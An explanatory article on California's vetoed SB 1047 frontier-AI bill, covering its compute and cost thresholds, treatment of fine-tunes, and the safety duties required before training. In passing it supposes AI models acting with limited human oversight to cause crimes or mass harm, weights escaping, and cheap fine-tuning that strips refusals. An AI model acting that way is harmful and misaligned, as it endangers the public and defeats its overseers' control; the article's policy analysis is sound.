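# California's SB 1047: the duties before AI training and the reasons for the veto

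## What was SB 1047?

SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, was a 2024 California bill that would have required developers of very large artificial intelligence (AI) models to take precautions against catastrophic harm, some of them before training began. State Senator Scott Wiener, a Democrat from San Francisco, wrote the bill. The legislature passed it in August, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

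A "frontier" model is one of the most capable models of the day. The bill used the term "covered model" for, roughly, a model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations at a cost above $100 million. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024), which examined the bill that June, described covered models as so advanced that nobody yet knew of one.

### Passage and veto

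Wiener introduced the bill on 7 February 2024. Three advocacy groups sponsored it: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice. (In California, a bill's sponsor is an outside group that promotes it, while the legislator who introduces it is its author.) The Senate passed a first version on 21 May by 32 votes to 1, according to BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 1047*. Legislators amended the text ten times, five in each house.

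Two rounds of amendments changed the bill substantially. In June the Assembly's privacy committee removed a "limited duty exemption", which would have let a developer avoid most of the requirements by certifying, before training, that its model would have no hazardous capabilities. On 15 August the Assembly's appropriations committee passed the bill with further changes, made after talks with industry. Tech Policy Press' *California Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) lists the main ones. Civil penalties replaced criminal penalties for perjury, a planned regulator called the Frontier Model Division was dropped, and the state attorney general lost some of the power to seek penalties before any harm had occurred. The legal standard for developers also changed from "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care", which requires them to act as a careful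 developer would but not to guarantee safety. Accounts from before mid-August therefore often describe a stricter bill than the one that reached the governor.

The Assembly passed the amended bill 48 to 16 on 28 August, though Wiener's office announced the vote that day as 49 to 15. The Senate accepted the Assembly's changes 30 to 9 on 29 August, and the bill went to Newsom on 9 September. He vetoed it on 29 September. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected mainly that a law aimed at the largest and most expensive models could miss smaller, specialized ones that were just as dangerous.

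The legislature could have overridden the veto with a two-thirds vote in both houses, which the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* called a major hurdle and an unusual step. The bill had received 30 of 40 votes in the Senate, enough for an override, but its 48 of 80 votes in the Assembly were six short of the 54 needed. The legislature did not override the veto.

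### Training, weights and compute

An AI model of the kind discussed here is a very large collection of numbers, called parameters or weights, arranged in a fixed structure called its architecture. The parameters determine what output the model gives for a given input, and training is the search for good values for them. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) describes training as an iterative process in which exposure to a large amount of data gradually changes the parameters. To train a language model, the computer has the model predict the next piece of a text, measures how far off the prediction was, and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It then repeats these steps with more text.

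When training starts, a model's weights are usually random and it can do nothing useful. A developer subject to SB 1047's earliest duties would have had an architecture, training data, a budget and a plan, but no working model to test.

Once a model is trained, its weights are the valuable part, because anyone with a copy of them, the code and enough hardware can run the model. The bill therefore treated the theft or escape of weights as a safety incident if it demonstrably raised the risk of catastrophe. Some developers keep the weights on their own machines and sell access. Others publish them. The *Glossary* of the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) says a model has open weights if the public can download them or get them by some other open route. Users can study such a model and adapt it freely, but they can also remove its safeguards, and the developer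 cannot recall the copies.

Adapting a model usually means fine-tuning it, or adjusting the weights of an already trained model by training it on additional data. Heim and Koessler put the compute needed for fine-tuning at around 1% of the initial training compute in most cases and about 14% in the largest case they knew of, excluding a small robotics model. A noticeable change in behavior can take far less. The Assembly's privacy committee cited OpenAI's guidance that a model begins to respond after 50 to 100 training examples, or about 200,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). The committee compared this with leaked and possibly unreliable figures for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, which put the initial training data at 13 trillion tokens, about 65 million times as much.

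The industry calls the long initial training run "pre-training" and later improvements, such as fine-tuning, "post-training". SB 1047's first duties applied before the initial run. Since 2024, the balance between the two phases has shifted toward post-training. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, find that gains in capability increasingly come from post-training techniques, including ones that let a model use more computing power while it works out an answer, though larger initial runs still bring improvements.

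Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The usual unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is a single operation such as adding or multiplying two numbers in the format computers use for fractions. A chip's speed is a different quantity, measured in FLOP per second. Heim and Koessler use the example of the Nvidia A100, a chip common in AI data centers in the early 2020s. It can perform 312 trillion FLOP per second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week. At that speed, reaching 10^26 FLOP would take roughly 530,000 chips for a week, or 10,000 for a year. Real training runs would need more chips or more time because they do not achieve the full rated speed.

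The bill used total operations to determine which models it covered. It also placed separate duties on the operator of a "computing cluster", which it defined partly by a theoretical capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second. A cluster with exactly that capacity, running at full speed, would take a million seconds, or between eleven and twelve days, to perform 10^26 operations.

A developer can estimate training compute before a run starts because the quantities that determine it are design choices. For the standard type of language model, a common rule of thumb is

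training compute ≈ 6 × (number of parameters) × (number of training tokens).

The six comes from about two operations per parameter to process each token (a multiplication and an addition) and about four more to work out how the weights should change. A model with one trillion parameters and 17 trillion tokens of training data would need about 10^26 FLOP. The developer can also estimate the total by multiplying the number of chips it has reserved by their realistic speed and the length of the run. It has to settle these numbers well in advance anyway, because a run of this size commits $100 million of computing time.

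The result is still an estimate. A developer may cut a run short or extend it, and Heim and Koessler acknowledge that there is no standard method for measuring training compute. They think the exact method matters little because the compute used in the largest runs was growing about fourfold a year. That argument is reasonable for a model far above or below a legal threshold, but weaker for one close to it.

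### Critical harm

The bill's safety duties turned on the idea of "critical harm". The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), defined it in section 22602(g) as harm of certain kinds that a covered model, or a copy or modified version of one, had "caused or materially enabled". There were four categories:

- mass casualties that follow from someone making or using a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
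- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, where a model conducts the attack or provides precise instructions for it;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a model that acts with limited human oversight, where its conduct results in death, great bodily injury, or damage to or loss of property, and would be a crime involving intent, recklessness or gross negligence if a human did the same (soliciting or abetting such a crime also counted);
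- other grave harms to public safety and security of comparable severity.

The weapons category did not include the $500 million threshold, which would have risen with inflation from 2026. A chemical attack that ruined a port but injured few people would therefore have had to qualify under another category. The bill gave no number for "mass casualties" and no test for "materially", so courts would have had to decide what both terms meant.

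The definition excluded three kinds of harm. The first was harm from information in a model's output that an ordinary person could reasonably have found in public sources other than a covered model. The second was harm from a model combined with other software, if the model had not materially contributed to that software's ability to do the damage, as when an attacker's program uses a language model only to translate its menus. The third was harm that the developer's creation, storage, use or release of the model had neither caused nor materially enabled.

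The exclusion for public information replaced a clause in an earlier draft that counted only harms that would be significantly more difficult to cause without a covered model. The Assembly's privacy committee was concerned that the earlier clause might exclude a stabbing spree by a robot, since the robot's maker could just as easily have used a knife. Wiener and the sponsors had meant to exempt only information available elsewhere, such as online, so the committee rewrote the clause to match. It still worried that the information found online might itself have come from another advanced AI. The final wording partly addresses that concern by referring to sources other than a covered model.

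### The three stages

Section 22603 imposed duties at three points in a model's life. Before the initial training of a covered model, a developer had to put cybersecurity protections in place, be able to shut the model down, and adopt and publish a written plan for managing the model's risks, called a safety and security protocol. The developer also had to meet a few related obligations before training.

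Before releasing the model, or using it for much beyond training and evaluation, the developer had to assess whether it could cause critical harm, keep test records that outsiders could use to repeat the tests, and take reasonable care to install safeguards. If an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, the bill prohibited the use or release. The developer then had to review all these measures yearly, undergo an independent audit every year from 2026, provide an annual compliance statement signed by a senior officer, and report any safety incident to the attorney general within 72 hours of learning of it.

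The bill let the attorney general sue over violations. It also required operators of large computing clusters to check who their customers were, protected whistleblowers, set up a Board of Frontier Models within state government, and laid plans for CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and startups.

### Supporters and opponents

The bill's best-known scientific supporters were Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, whose research underlies much of modern AI. They joined the law professor Lawrence Lessig and the computer scientist Stuart Russell in calling it the "bare minimum" for effective regulation in their *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (2024). Elon Musk backed it, as did around 120 current and former employees of leading AI companies, according to Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024). The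 supporters' chief reason, which Wiener gave in his office's *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, was that the large developers had already promised to monitor and reduce these risks, but nobody could enforce a voluntary promise.

Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, mainly arguing that it would hamper innovation (Axios, *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill*, 2024). The California Chamber of Commerce, the state's main business lobby, agreed and stressed that developers would be liable for what other people did with their models (*Vote "No" on SB 1047*, 2024). In its letter to Wiener, OpenAI (2024) also argued that the federal government should set the rules for frontier models. Several Democratic members of Congress from California, including Nancy Pelosi, also opposed the bill.

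Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had asked for amendments and got many of them. It wrote to Newsom on 21 August that the bill's benefits now "likely outweigh its costs", but said it was not certain of this (Anthropic, 2024).

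## Which models would the bill have covered?

Until the end of 2026, a newly trained model would have been a covered model only if it met two conditions in section 22602(e) of the California Legislature's final text. Its training had to use more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations (the compute threshold), and that amount of computing power had to cost more than $100 million (the cost threshold).

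The bill required developers to calculate the cost of a training run using the average market price of cloud compute (the rent that data-center companies charge for computing time) at the start of training, "as reasonably assessed by the developer". A company that owned its chips or had negotiated a discount would still have used the market price. Salaries, data and buildings did not count towards the $100 million, and a change in rents during training could not move a model into or out of the definition.

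Fine-tuning a covered model would also have created a new covered model if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million, again at average cloud prices when the work began. From January 2026, the $10 million and $100 million thresholds would have risen each year with California's consumer price index, rounded to the nearest $100. With inflation at 3% a year, the $100 million threshold would have reached about $116 million after five years.

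The bill's wording left unclear whether a developer's own post-training counted toward the compute threshold. Suppose a company spends 8 × 10^25 operations on the initial run and another 4 × 10^25 on improving the model afterwards. If both phases count as training, the total is 1.2 × 10^26 and the model exceeds the threshold. If the second phase counts as fine-tuning, the model is not covered, because the fine-tuning clause applied only to models that were already covered. The bill's definition of a developer refers to "initial training", which supports counting only the initial run, but the text does not settle the question. The question matters more now than in 2024 because developers get a growing share of their gains from post-training.

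### Where the thresholds came from

The compute threshold matches the one in Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), which President Joe Biden signed on 30 October 2023. The law firm Orrick (2024) pointed out the match while the bill was before the legislature. The bill's definition of a computing cluster also repeats the order's figures for speed and networking, so its drafters fairly clearly borrowed from the order.

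The order only required developers to report to the federal government when they trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, whereas SB 1047 would have required them to take precautions. The order also set a much lower threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained primarily on biological sequence data, such as gene and protein sequences. SB 1047 adopted only the 10^26 threshold.

Both governments deliberately set the general threshold above the compute used to train any existing model. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection estimated in June 2024 that the most advanced models had used roughly a tenth of that amount, and Heim and Koessler found that no developer had officially reported a model above the threshold by that July. In February 2025, *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) still reported no known model above it. The European Union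 had set its threshold ten times lower, at 10^25.

An early draft of SB 1047 tied the number to the year 2024. According to a footnote in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)*, the words "in 2024" had been left in the definition by mistake, and Wiener agreed to remove them.

The order had no equivalent of the bill's cost threshold, which supporters presented as protection for small companies. The campaign page *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?* said that the vast majority of AI startups, and everyone who only builds applications on existing models, would have few or no new duties.

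President Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but this would not have changed the bill, which wrote the number into state law. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) argues that the order had by then shown that governments can administer reporting rules based on compute, although nobody had tested whether the reports would be accurate if a developer wanted to mislead. It also finds that neither the order nor the EU's law came with an independent technical way to check a developer's figures.

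SB 1047 would have required operators of large computing clusters to assess whether a customer renting enough capacity to train a covered model intended to do so, and to keep records for the attorney general. This check was only partial, because a developer training a model in its own data center would have had no outside operator to keep such records.

### What 10^26 operations cost

To convert operations into dollars, divide the total by the number of operations a chip performs in an hour, then multiply by the hourly rent:

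cost = training compute ÷ (sustained speed × 3,600) × price per chip-hour.

The sustained speed is the chip's average speed over a real training run. Nvidia rates the H100, the usual chip for training large models when the bill was before the legislature, at about 9.9 × 10^14 FLOP per second for 16-bit numbers. If a run achieves 40% of that, a plausible figure for a well-managed run, each chip sustains about 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second. A run of 10^26 FLOP then needs about 69 million chip-hours. At $2 per chip-hour, the run costs about $139 million, which is above the bill's $100 million threshold. The cost falls below the threshold if the price is less than about $1.44 per chip-hour.

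The B200, from Nvidia's next generation of chips, is rated at about 2.25 × 10^15 FLOP per second in the same format. At 40% of that speed, the run needs only 31 million chip-hours, and the break-even rent is about $3.24 an hour.

Actual rents in 2026 fell on both sides of these lines. 中财网's *B200租金暴涨94% AI算力荒延续* (2026), a June report on a Chinese financial news site, said that B200 rents had risen 94%, from $2.63 to $5.10 an hour, and one-year H100 contracts from $1.70 to $2.35. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reported that in mid-October an index of actual H100 transactions at "neoclouds", companies that specialize in renting out AI chips, stood at $2.74. The median advertised rate, from 36 listings by 34 providers, was $3.53. At the speeds assumed above, these rents give the following costs for a run of 10^26 FLOP.

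| Chip and type of price | Price per chip-hour | Cost of 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| H100, one-year contract, before the rise | $1.70 | $118 million |
| H100, one-year contract, June 2026 | $2.35 | $163 million |
| H100, transactions, October 2026 | $2.74 | $190 million |
| H100, advertised, October 2026 | $3.53 | $245 million |
| B200, before the rise | $2.63 | $81 million |
| B200, after the rise | $5.10 | $157 million |

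The two B200 rows show the weakness of the cost threshold. Two developers could have trained equally dangerous models with identical runs on identical chips, but the bill's duties would have applied only to the one that started after the rent increase.

The main long-term worry is that computing gets cheaper. Each time the price of an operation halves, $100 million buys a run twice as large. On H100s at $1 an hour, the cost threshold would exempt runs of up to 1.44 × 10^26 FLOP, and at 50 cents up to 2.88 × 10^26, both well past the compute threshold. Better chips have the same effect as lower rental prices. At $2.63 an hour, $100 million buys 1.23 × 10^26 FLOP on B200s but only about 5.5 × 10^25 on H100s. The inflation adjustment would have widened the exemption further, since it could raise the $100 million threshold while computing got cheaper.

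The drift is not steady, though, and it reversed for part of 2026. At the October transaction price, $100 million bought only about 5.3 × 10^25 FLOP on H100s, so any H100 run that passed the compute threshold would have easily passed the cost threshold too. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* has since reported a glut of servers and sliding rents, so the balance may shift again. The cost threshold would have seemed harmless in June 2026, but before the B200 increase it would already have exempted some runs.

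The bill also did not say whether to calculate the "average market price" from transactions or advertisements, or from short rentals or yearly contracts. The two October figures for the same chip differ by 29%. The choice would not matter for most runs, but it could decide whether a run near the $100 million threshold was covered. For example, the bill counted operations regardless of their numerical precision, and some developers do part of their training with 8-bit numbers, for which the H100's rated speed is twice as high. If the sustained speed also doubled, a run of 10^26 operations would cost $95 million at the transaction price and $123 million at the advertised one. A developer could have used the lower figure and plausibly argued that its assessment was reasonable.

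A recognized reference price for AI computing would have helped, but none existed in 2024. *Nvidia GPU rentals become a tradable commodity on 5 October* (Dina, 2026) describes plans by the exchange operator CME for futures contracts on H100 and B200 rental prices, which would provide the first public reference price.

### Fine-tunes and derivatives

Anyone whose fine-tuning met the bill's test would have become the developer of a new covered model, with all of a developer's duties. The original developer was meant to stay responsible for smaller modifications, because its duties extended to "covered model derivatives" as well as to the model itself.

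Section 22602(f) defined four kinds of derivative: an unmodified copy; a copy with post-training modifications unrelated to fine-tuning, such as access to new tools; a copy combined with other software; and a copy fine-tuned with no more than 3 × 10^25 operations.

In the June draft, the fourth clause contained nothing else. The Assembly committee doubted that this was workable because it made the original developer responsible for modifications made with up to nearly a third of the compute used to train the model. The final text added an odd cost condition in section 22602(f)(3), under which a fine-tuned copy below the compute limit is a derivative only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. Read literally, this means that a $1 million fine-tune produces neither a covered model nor a fine-tuned derivative.

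The sponsors' *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* instead describes a derivative as any copy or modified version of a covered model, with no minimum cost. The $10 million figure serves only to protect people who spend less than that on fine-tuning, by not counting them as developers or giving them any obligations. On this reading, a model fine-tuned for less than $10 million is still a derivative, and the original developer has to take reasonable care about it.

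Most fine-tuning would have been covered under one reading but not the other. Heim and Koessler put typical fine-tuning at 1% of the initial training compute. For a model right at the threshold, that is 10^24 FLOP, which costs about $1.9 million on H100s at the October 2026 transaction price. Their largest case, at about 14%, would cost around $27 million, so the literal text includes this rare, expensive kind of modification but not the ordinary kind.

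Inexpensive additional training can also be worrying. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, wrote in a 2023 CNAS commentary on the executive order that a few hundred dollars of additional training is often enough to modify a model that cost tens of millions. He added that this training can easily remove a model's refusals of dangerous requests.

The literal result looks like a drafting error, and a court would have had ways to avoid it. Section 7 called for the bill to be liberally construed to serve its purposes. The safety and security protocol had to describe how the developer's tests dealt with post-training modifications, including fine-tuning at any cost. A court could also have found that the original model "materially enabled" the harm done by a copy fine-tuned at low cost, in which case it would not have mattered whether the copy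 was a derivative. And a fine-tuned copy running inside an application might have qualified under the clause on combination with other software.

The sponsors' reading makes better sense of the bill as a whole, because a literal reading would hold a company responsible for a stranger's $20 million modification but not for a $1 million one. That reading is still uncertain, since the bill states the $10 million condition explicitly and a sponsor's summary is not law. A developer facing a penalty could have pointed to the bill's plain wording.

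### Six cases

The table shows how the definition applies to six models. Costs are based on average cloud prices at the start of training or fine-tuning, and both fine-tuned models start from a covered model.

| Model | Compute | Cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| New general model | 2 × 10^26 FLOP | $150 million | Covered |
| The same run at lower prices | 2 × 10^26 FLOP | $90 million | Not covered: too cheap |
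| New general model | 5 × 10^25 FLOP | $300 million | Not covered: too little compute |
| Large fine-tune | 4 × 10^25 FLOP | $20 million | New covered model |
| Small fine-tune | Below 3 × 10^25 FLOP | $1 million | Not a new covered model; status as a derivative unclear |
| Protein model | Below 10^26 FLOP | $5 million | Not covered: fails both tests |

Falling prices would eventually produce a case like the $90 million run. That total implies renting H100s for about 65 cents an hour, less than a quarter of the October 2026 transaction price, or B200s for about $1.46. A developer could not have avoided coverage by negotiating a discount. If it paid $90 million for computing that would cost $150 million at average prices, its model would still have been covered.

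The $300 million run is much less likely. It implies about $8.64 per H100-hour, more than three times the transaction price, so a developer would have to use its chips very inefficiently to spend that much. But at the transaction price, every H100 run between about 5.3 × 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP costs more than $100 million and still falls outside the bill.

The company behind the $20 million fine-tune would itself have become a developer, and would have had to meet the duties required ahead of training before it began fine-tuning. If it had started from a model that was not covered, the fine-tuning clause would not have applied, however much it spent. The bill also had no rule for adding up successive fine-tunes, so two companies could each have applied 2 × 10^25 operations to the same model, one after the other, and each stayed under the limit.

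The protein model is the sort of specialized model Newsom referred to in his veto message, and the bill's coverage of such models was narrower than that of the federal order it borrowed from. On H100s at the October transaction price, $5 million buys about 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP. That is a small fraction of SB 1047's compute threshold but about 26 times the order's threshold for biological models, which a developer could reach for about $190,000. While the order was in force, the protein model's developer would have had to report it to the federal government but would have had no duties under SB 1047.

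### Updating the thresholds

California's Government Operations Agency would have had to issue regulations updating the compute thresholds for new models (10^26) and for fine-tunes by 1 January 2027, and every year after that. The Board of Frontier Models, a nine-member body with seats for the AI industry, the open-source community and experts in weapons, cybersecurity and AI safety, would have had to approve each update. If the agency missed the first deadline, the original thresholds would have stayed in force until it acted.

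The new figures had to reflect technological developments, scientific literature and widely accepted standards, and to capture models that "pose significant risk" of critical harm. The June draft used "greatest risk", which would have pointed the agency towards a smaller group of models. The agency also had to consider input from industry, academics, the open-source community and government bodies, along with any similar thresholds in federal law or guidance. The most obvious federal comparison, Executive Order 14110, was revoked in January 2025, before the first update was due.

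Another factor was the compute used to train covered models identified as reasonably likely to cause critical harm. This factor is somewhat circular, because a dangerous model below the thresholds would not be a covered model and so would not count as evidence. The agency could still have considered evidence about such a model as part of the scientific literature.

The Assembly committee saw reasons to move the compute threshold in either direction. Models trained with 10^26 operations might prove harmless, and testing them rigorously would make little sense once other models had been trained with a thousand times as much compute. Alternatively, better data and designs might make a model trained with 10^25 operations dangerous, which would require lowering the threshold.

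The agency could have dealt with the first problem by itself, but not the second, because it had no power over the dollar amounts. Only the legislature could change the $100 million floor, which was set in the statute. The sponsors' walkthrough says so twice, and the committee cited it to reassure the bill's critics. The committee also recognized that if 10^26-operation models proved broadly dangerous and their cost fell below $100 million, the legislature would have to pass a new law.

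The cost floor would have severely limited the agency's power to lower the compute threshold. If the agency had cut the threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 operations in late 2026, a run of 10^25 operations would still have been exempt, because it costs about $19 million on H100s at the October transaction price. Every other run below about 5.3 × 10^25 operations would have been exempt too. Even a threshold of 10^23, the figure in the federal order, would not have covered a protein model that cost $5 million to train.

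### Whistleblowers and smaller models

One provision would also have applied to models below the thresholds. Section 22607(a)(1)(B) would have protected employees who told the attorney general or the state's Labor Commissioner that an AI model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, "including a model that is not a covered model or a covered model derivative". An employer could not have prevented such a report or retaliated for it, even if the employer had broken no law.

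However, this protection would have applied only to workers at developers of covered models and at their contractors and subcontractors. It would have protected a biologist at a large AI company who reported a hazardous protein model that the company was building alongside its covered models. It would not have protected a biologist at a startup that made only protein models, unless the startup was a contractor of a covered developer.

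The clause is also hard to reconcile with the bill's definition of critical harm, which included only harm from a covered model or a derivative. Under that definition, no other model could cause critical harm, so the words about other models would have no effect. Courts generally avoid readings that make part of a statute meaningless, so a judge would probably have read "critical harm" here as damage of the same kind and scale from any model.

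## What did a developer have to do before training began?

Section 22603(a) of SB 1047's final text listed eight duties that a developer had to meet "before beginning to initially train a covered model". Some covered security and shutdown. Most of the others concerned the safety and security protocol: what it had to contain, who in the company was responsible for it, how long the company had to keep it, and who could read it. The last was a general duty to take other appropriate measures.

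### Security and shutdown

The developer had to guard the model, and every derivative the developer controlled, against unauthorized access, misuse and unsafe modification, using "reasonable administrative, technical, and physical cybersecurity protections". The protections had to be appropriate to the model's risks, including the risk from "advanced persistent threats". The bill defined these as adversaries with great expertise and resources who combine methods such as hacking, physical intrusion and deception to get into an organization's systems and stay there. Foreign intelligence services are the usual example. Controls that could stop ordinary criminals might therefore have been inadequate for a model that a government would want to steal.

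No trained weights exist when training begins, but developers save copies of the weights at intervals so that a hardware failure does not force them to start over. The later copies are nearly as valuable as the finished model, and a thief could take one weeks before the developer planned to release the model.

The bill let the developer choose its security methods. The U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a draft of voluntary federal guidance, illustrates what a careful developer might do. It suggests limiting which employees can access the weights, requiring two people to act together for sensitive access, and guarding against very large data transfers. If a developer's safety plan depends on keeping a model confidential, the draft also recommends building the model only after sufficiently reducing the risk of theft, and adjusting or halting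 the work if that risk rises. SB 1047 had no explicit rule like this, though a developer could have written one into its protocol.

The developer also had to be able to "promptly enact a full shutdown", which meant stopping the training run and every copy of the model under its control.

### Inside the safety and security protocol

The bill's definition required the protocol to cover the model's whole life and make compliance a condition of training the model, running it, possessing it or giving outsiders access to it. The protocol also had to be "written and separate", which presumably meant a standalone document rather than parts of other company policies. Section 22603(a)(3) set out nine requirements for its contents, lettered (A) to (I).

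Item (A) set the standard for the whole plan. The protocol had to specify protections and procedures that, if the developer carried them out successfully, would meet its duty to take reasonable care to avoid producing a model with an unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling critical harm. For example, if a developer expected its model to be good at biology but wrote a protocol with no measures against weapons work, the plan would have been inadequate even if every employee followed it perfectly. Because the duty covered "producing" a model, it applied even to a dangerous model that the developer never released.

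Under item (B), the protocol had to state its requirements objectively and in enough detail that the developer or a third party could readily tell whether the developer had followed them. For example, "No more than 25 named employees may access the weights, and two of them must approve each copy" would pass because an auditor could check the list and the access log, while "We will restrict access to the weights appropriately" would be too vague to pass.

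Items (C), (D) and (E) covered testing. The developer had to identify a procedure for testing, with reasonable care, whether the model or any derivative of it posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The tests could account for safeguards "as appropriate". That qualification matters because a model trained to refuse dangerous requests can look harmless in tests even if someone could later remove the refusals.

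Item (D) therefore required the developer to describe in detail how its tests would assess the risks of later modifications. The bill defined modifications broadly, to include fine-tuning the model, giving it new tools or data, removing its safeguards and building it into other software. A serious testing plan would probably have had testers make some of these modifications themselves. The U.S. AI Safety Institute recommends that testers get the best performance they can out of a model, by fine-tuning it if necessary, and allow for any gap between their own resources and an attacker's.

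Item (E) required the protocol to describe how the tests would address the possibility that someone could use the model to modify AI models or create another covered model in a way that might lead to critical harm. One example is an AI system able to do much of the engineering for a more dangerous successor. The bill did not specify what test result should worry the developer.

Items (F) and (G) overlap. Item (F) required the developer to describe in detail how it would fulfill its obligations under the whole chapter, including the whistleblower rules. Item (G) required the same for the safeguards and requirements in section 22603 alone. Together, they required a plan written before training to cover the duties that came with release, including test records, safeguards and incident reports.

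Item (H) required the developer to describe the conditions under which it would carry out a full shutdown. The bill did not specify the conditions, so each developer would have chosen its own.

Finally, item (I) required the protocol to describe how it could be changed. A company could revise its protocol without outside consent, even during a training run, but had to publish the updated version within 30 days of any material change. The public might therefore not have learned of a weakened test until a month after the company adopted it, though the revised protocol would still have had to meet the standard in item (A).

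### Responsibility, records and publication

SB 1047 required the developer to ensure that its safety protocol was "implemented as written". The developer also had to designate senior personnel to be responsible for compliance by employees and contractors, monitor how the protocol was working and report on it.

The developer had to keep an unredacted copy of its safety and security protocol for as long as the model was available for commercial or public use, plus five years, with a dated record of every revision. It also had to review the protocol every year to account for changes in the model's capabilities and in industry practice.

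The developer had to publish a redacted version of its safety protocol and send a copy to the attorney general. Pillsbury (2024), a law firm, stressed in a summary for clients that a company would have had to post its testing plans and shutdown conditions before training. The developer could redact only what was reasonably necessary to protect public safety, trade secrets or information that other laws made confidential. The attorney general could demand the full text, but the bill exempted it from California's public records law, so members of the public could not have checked whether a redaction was justified.

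The eighth duty was to take reasonable care to implement "other appropriate measures" against unreasonable risks of critical harm. A developer therefore could not treat the first seven duties as a complete checklist, and had to work out what else the law might require because the bill gave no examples.

### Duties that outlast the starting date

A developer could not complete all of these duties before training started. The annual review had to consider how a model's capabilities had changed, which requires an existing model, and the developer had to keep a record for five years after withdrawing the model. It also had to ensure that staff followed the protocol throughout training and afterwards. Pillsbury nonetheless lists the annual review and the record keeping under "pre-training requirements", as the bill's own arrangement suggests.

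The sponsors' *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* lists these duties under the heading "Prior to training" but describes them as things developers must do "prior to and during training". On this reading, a developer must have security, shutdown capability, a protocol, responsible staff and publication in place before training starts, and must maintain them afterward. The duties of review and retention also continue from that point.

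A court would almost certainly have read the section this way, because a literal reading would have made it impossible to train a covered model lawfully. Under this reading, a company that published an excellent protocol in September and stopped following it in October would have violated section 22603(a), even though it had complied on the first day. The reading leaves a small gap, because the bill did not say whether the first annual review was due a year after the company adopted the protocol or a year after training began.

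### Reasonable care without a model

Reasonable care is the ordinary standard of negligence law, which makes people pay for the harm their carelessness causes. In *Negligence Liability for AI Developers*, Choi (2024) explains that the standard is objective, meaning that it depends on what a reasonably prudent person in the same position would have done. A developer therefore cannot plead ignorance of a technique that others commonly use. Following industry practice is not a complete defense either, because a whole industry can be careless. But the law does not expect a developer to adopt research that is not yet well established in practice.

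The sponsors' summary defines an unreasonable risk as one that a reasonable person would not find reasonable, which does not help much. Courts often compare the cost of a precaution with the harm it would prevent. In a 1947 case, the American judge Learned Hand wrote the comparison as a formula, under which a person is careless to omit a precaution if

B < P × L,

where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of harm without it and L the size of the loss. If the precaution reduces the probability without eliminating it, P becomes the size of the reduction. Say a security measure costs $5 million and cuts the chance of a $500 million loss from 3% to 1%. It prevents an expected loss of $10 million, so a developer who leaves it out is careless.

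A developer with no model to test cannot calculate P with any confidence. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the Chamber of Commerce had made a similar objection to an early draft, arguing that developers could not vouch for a model's safety until they had trained it. The objection is much weaker against the final bill, which required a careful plan before training and did not require developers to assess the model itself until later.

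Developers can also plan sensibly for a model that does not exist yet. The U.S. AI Safety Institute advises them to begin by forecasting what the new model may be able to do, using "proxy models", which are models already in use whose capabilities resemble those they expect from the new one. Before training, they should then draw up threat profiles, each identifying who might misuse the model, the chain of tasks needed to cause harm, and the tasks where the model would help. For each profile, they should estimate the likelihood and impact of harm, compared with what attackers can already do with existing tools. If the forecast is uncertain, they should plan to measure the model's capabilities more often during development.

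The same guidance says that such forecasts are weak. More data, compute and parameters tend to improve performance, but their relationship to any particular dangerous capability is uncertain. Under a standard of reasonable care, a developer could have made a wrong forecast without breaking the law. If it had studied comparable models, and its protocol included tests that could detect an unexpected skill in virology, failing to predict that skill would not by itself have shown carelessness. A developer that made no forecast, or ignored evidence from an earlier model, would have been in a much weaker legal position.

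Under Section 22606(b), courts judging a developer's care could consider the quality of its protocol, how faithfully it followed the protocol, how both compared with those of developers of similarly powerful models, and how rigorously it investigated and managed the risks. None of these was conclusive. Courts would have had to be careful with the comparison to other developers, because only a handful of companies train models of this size and they might share the same weaknesses.

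More broadly, Choi argues that the reasonableness standard works less well where experts disagree about good practice, as they long have about software development. He suggests that AI developers may fit better under the "customary care" standard for doctors and lawyers, which accepts any established school of practice. SB 1047 instead tried to narrow the disagreement by requiring developers to consider industry best practices and guidance from federal and other standard-setting bodies. From 2027, California's Government Operations Agency would have issued its own guidance on the duties every year. The sponsors describe this guidance as voluntary.

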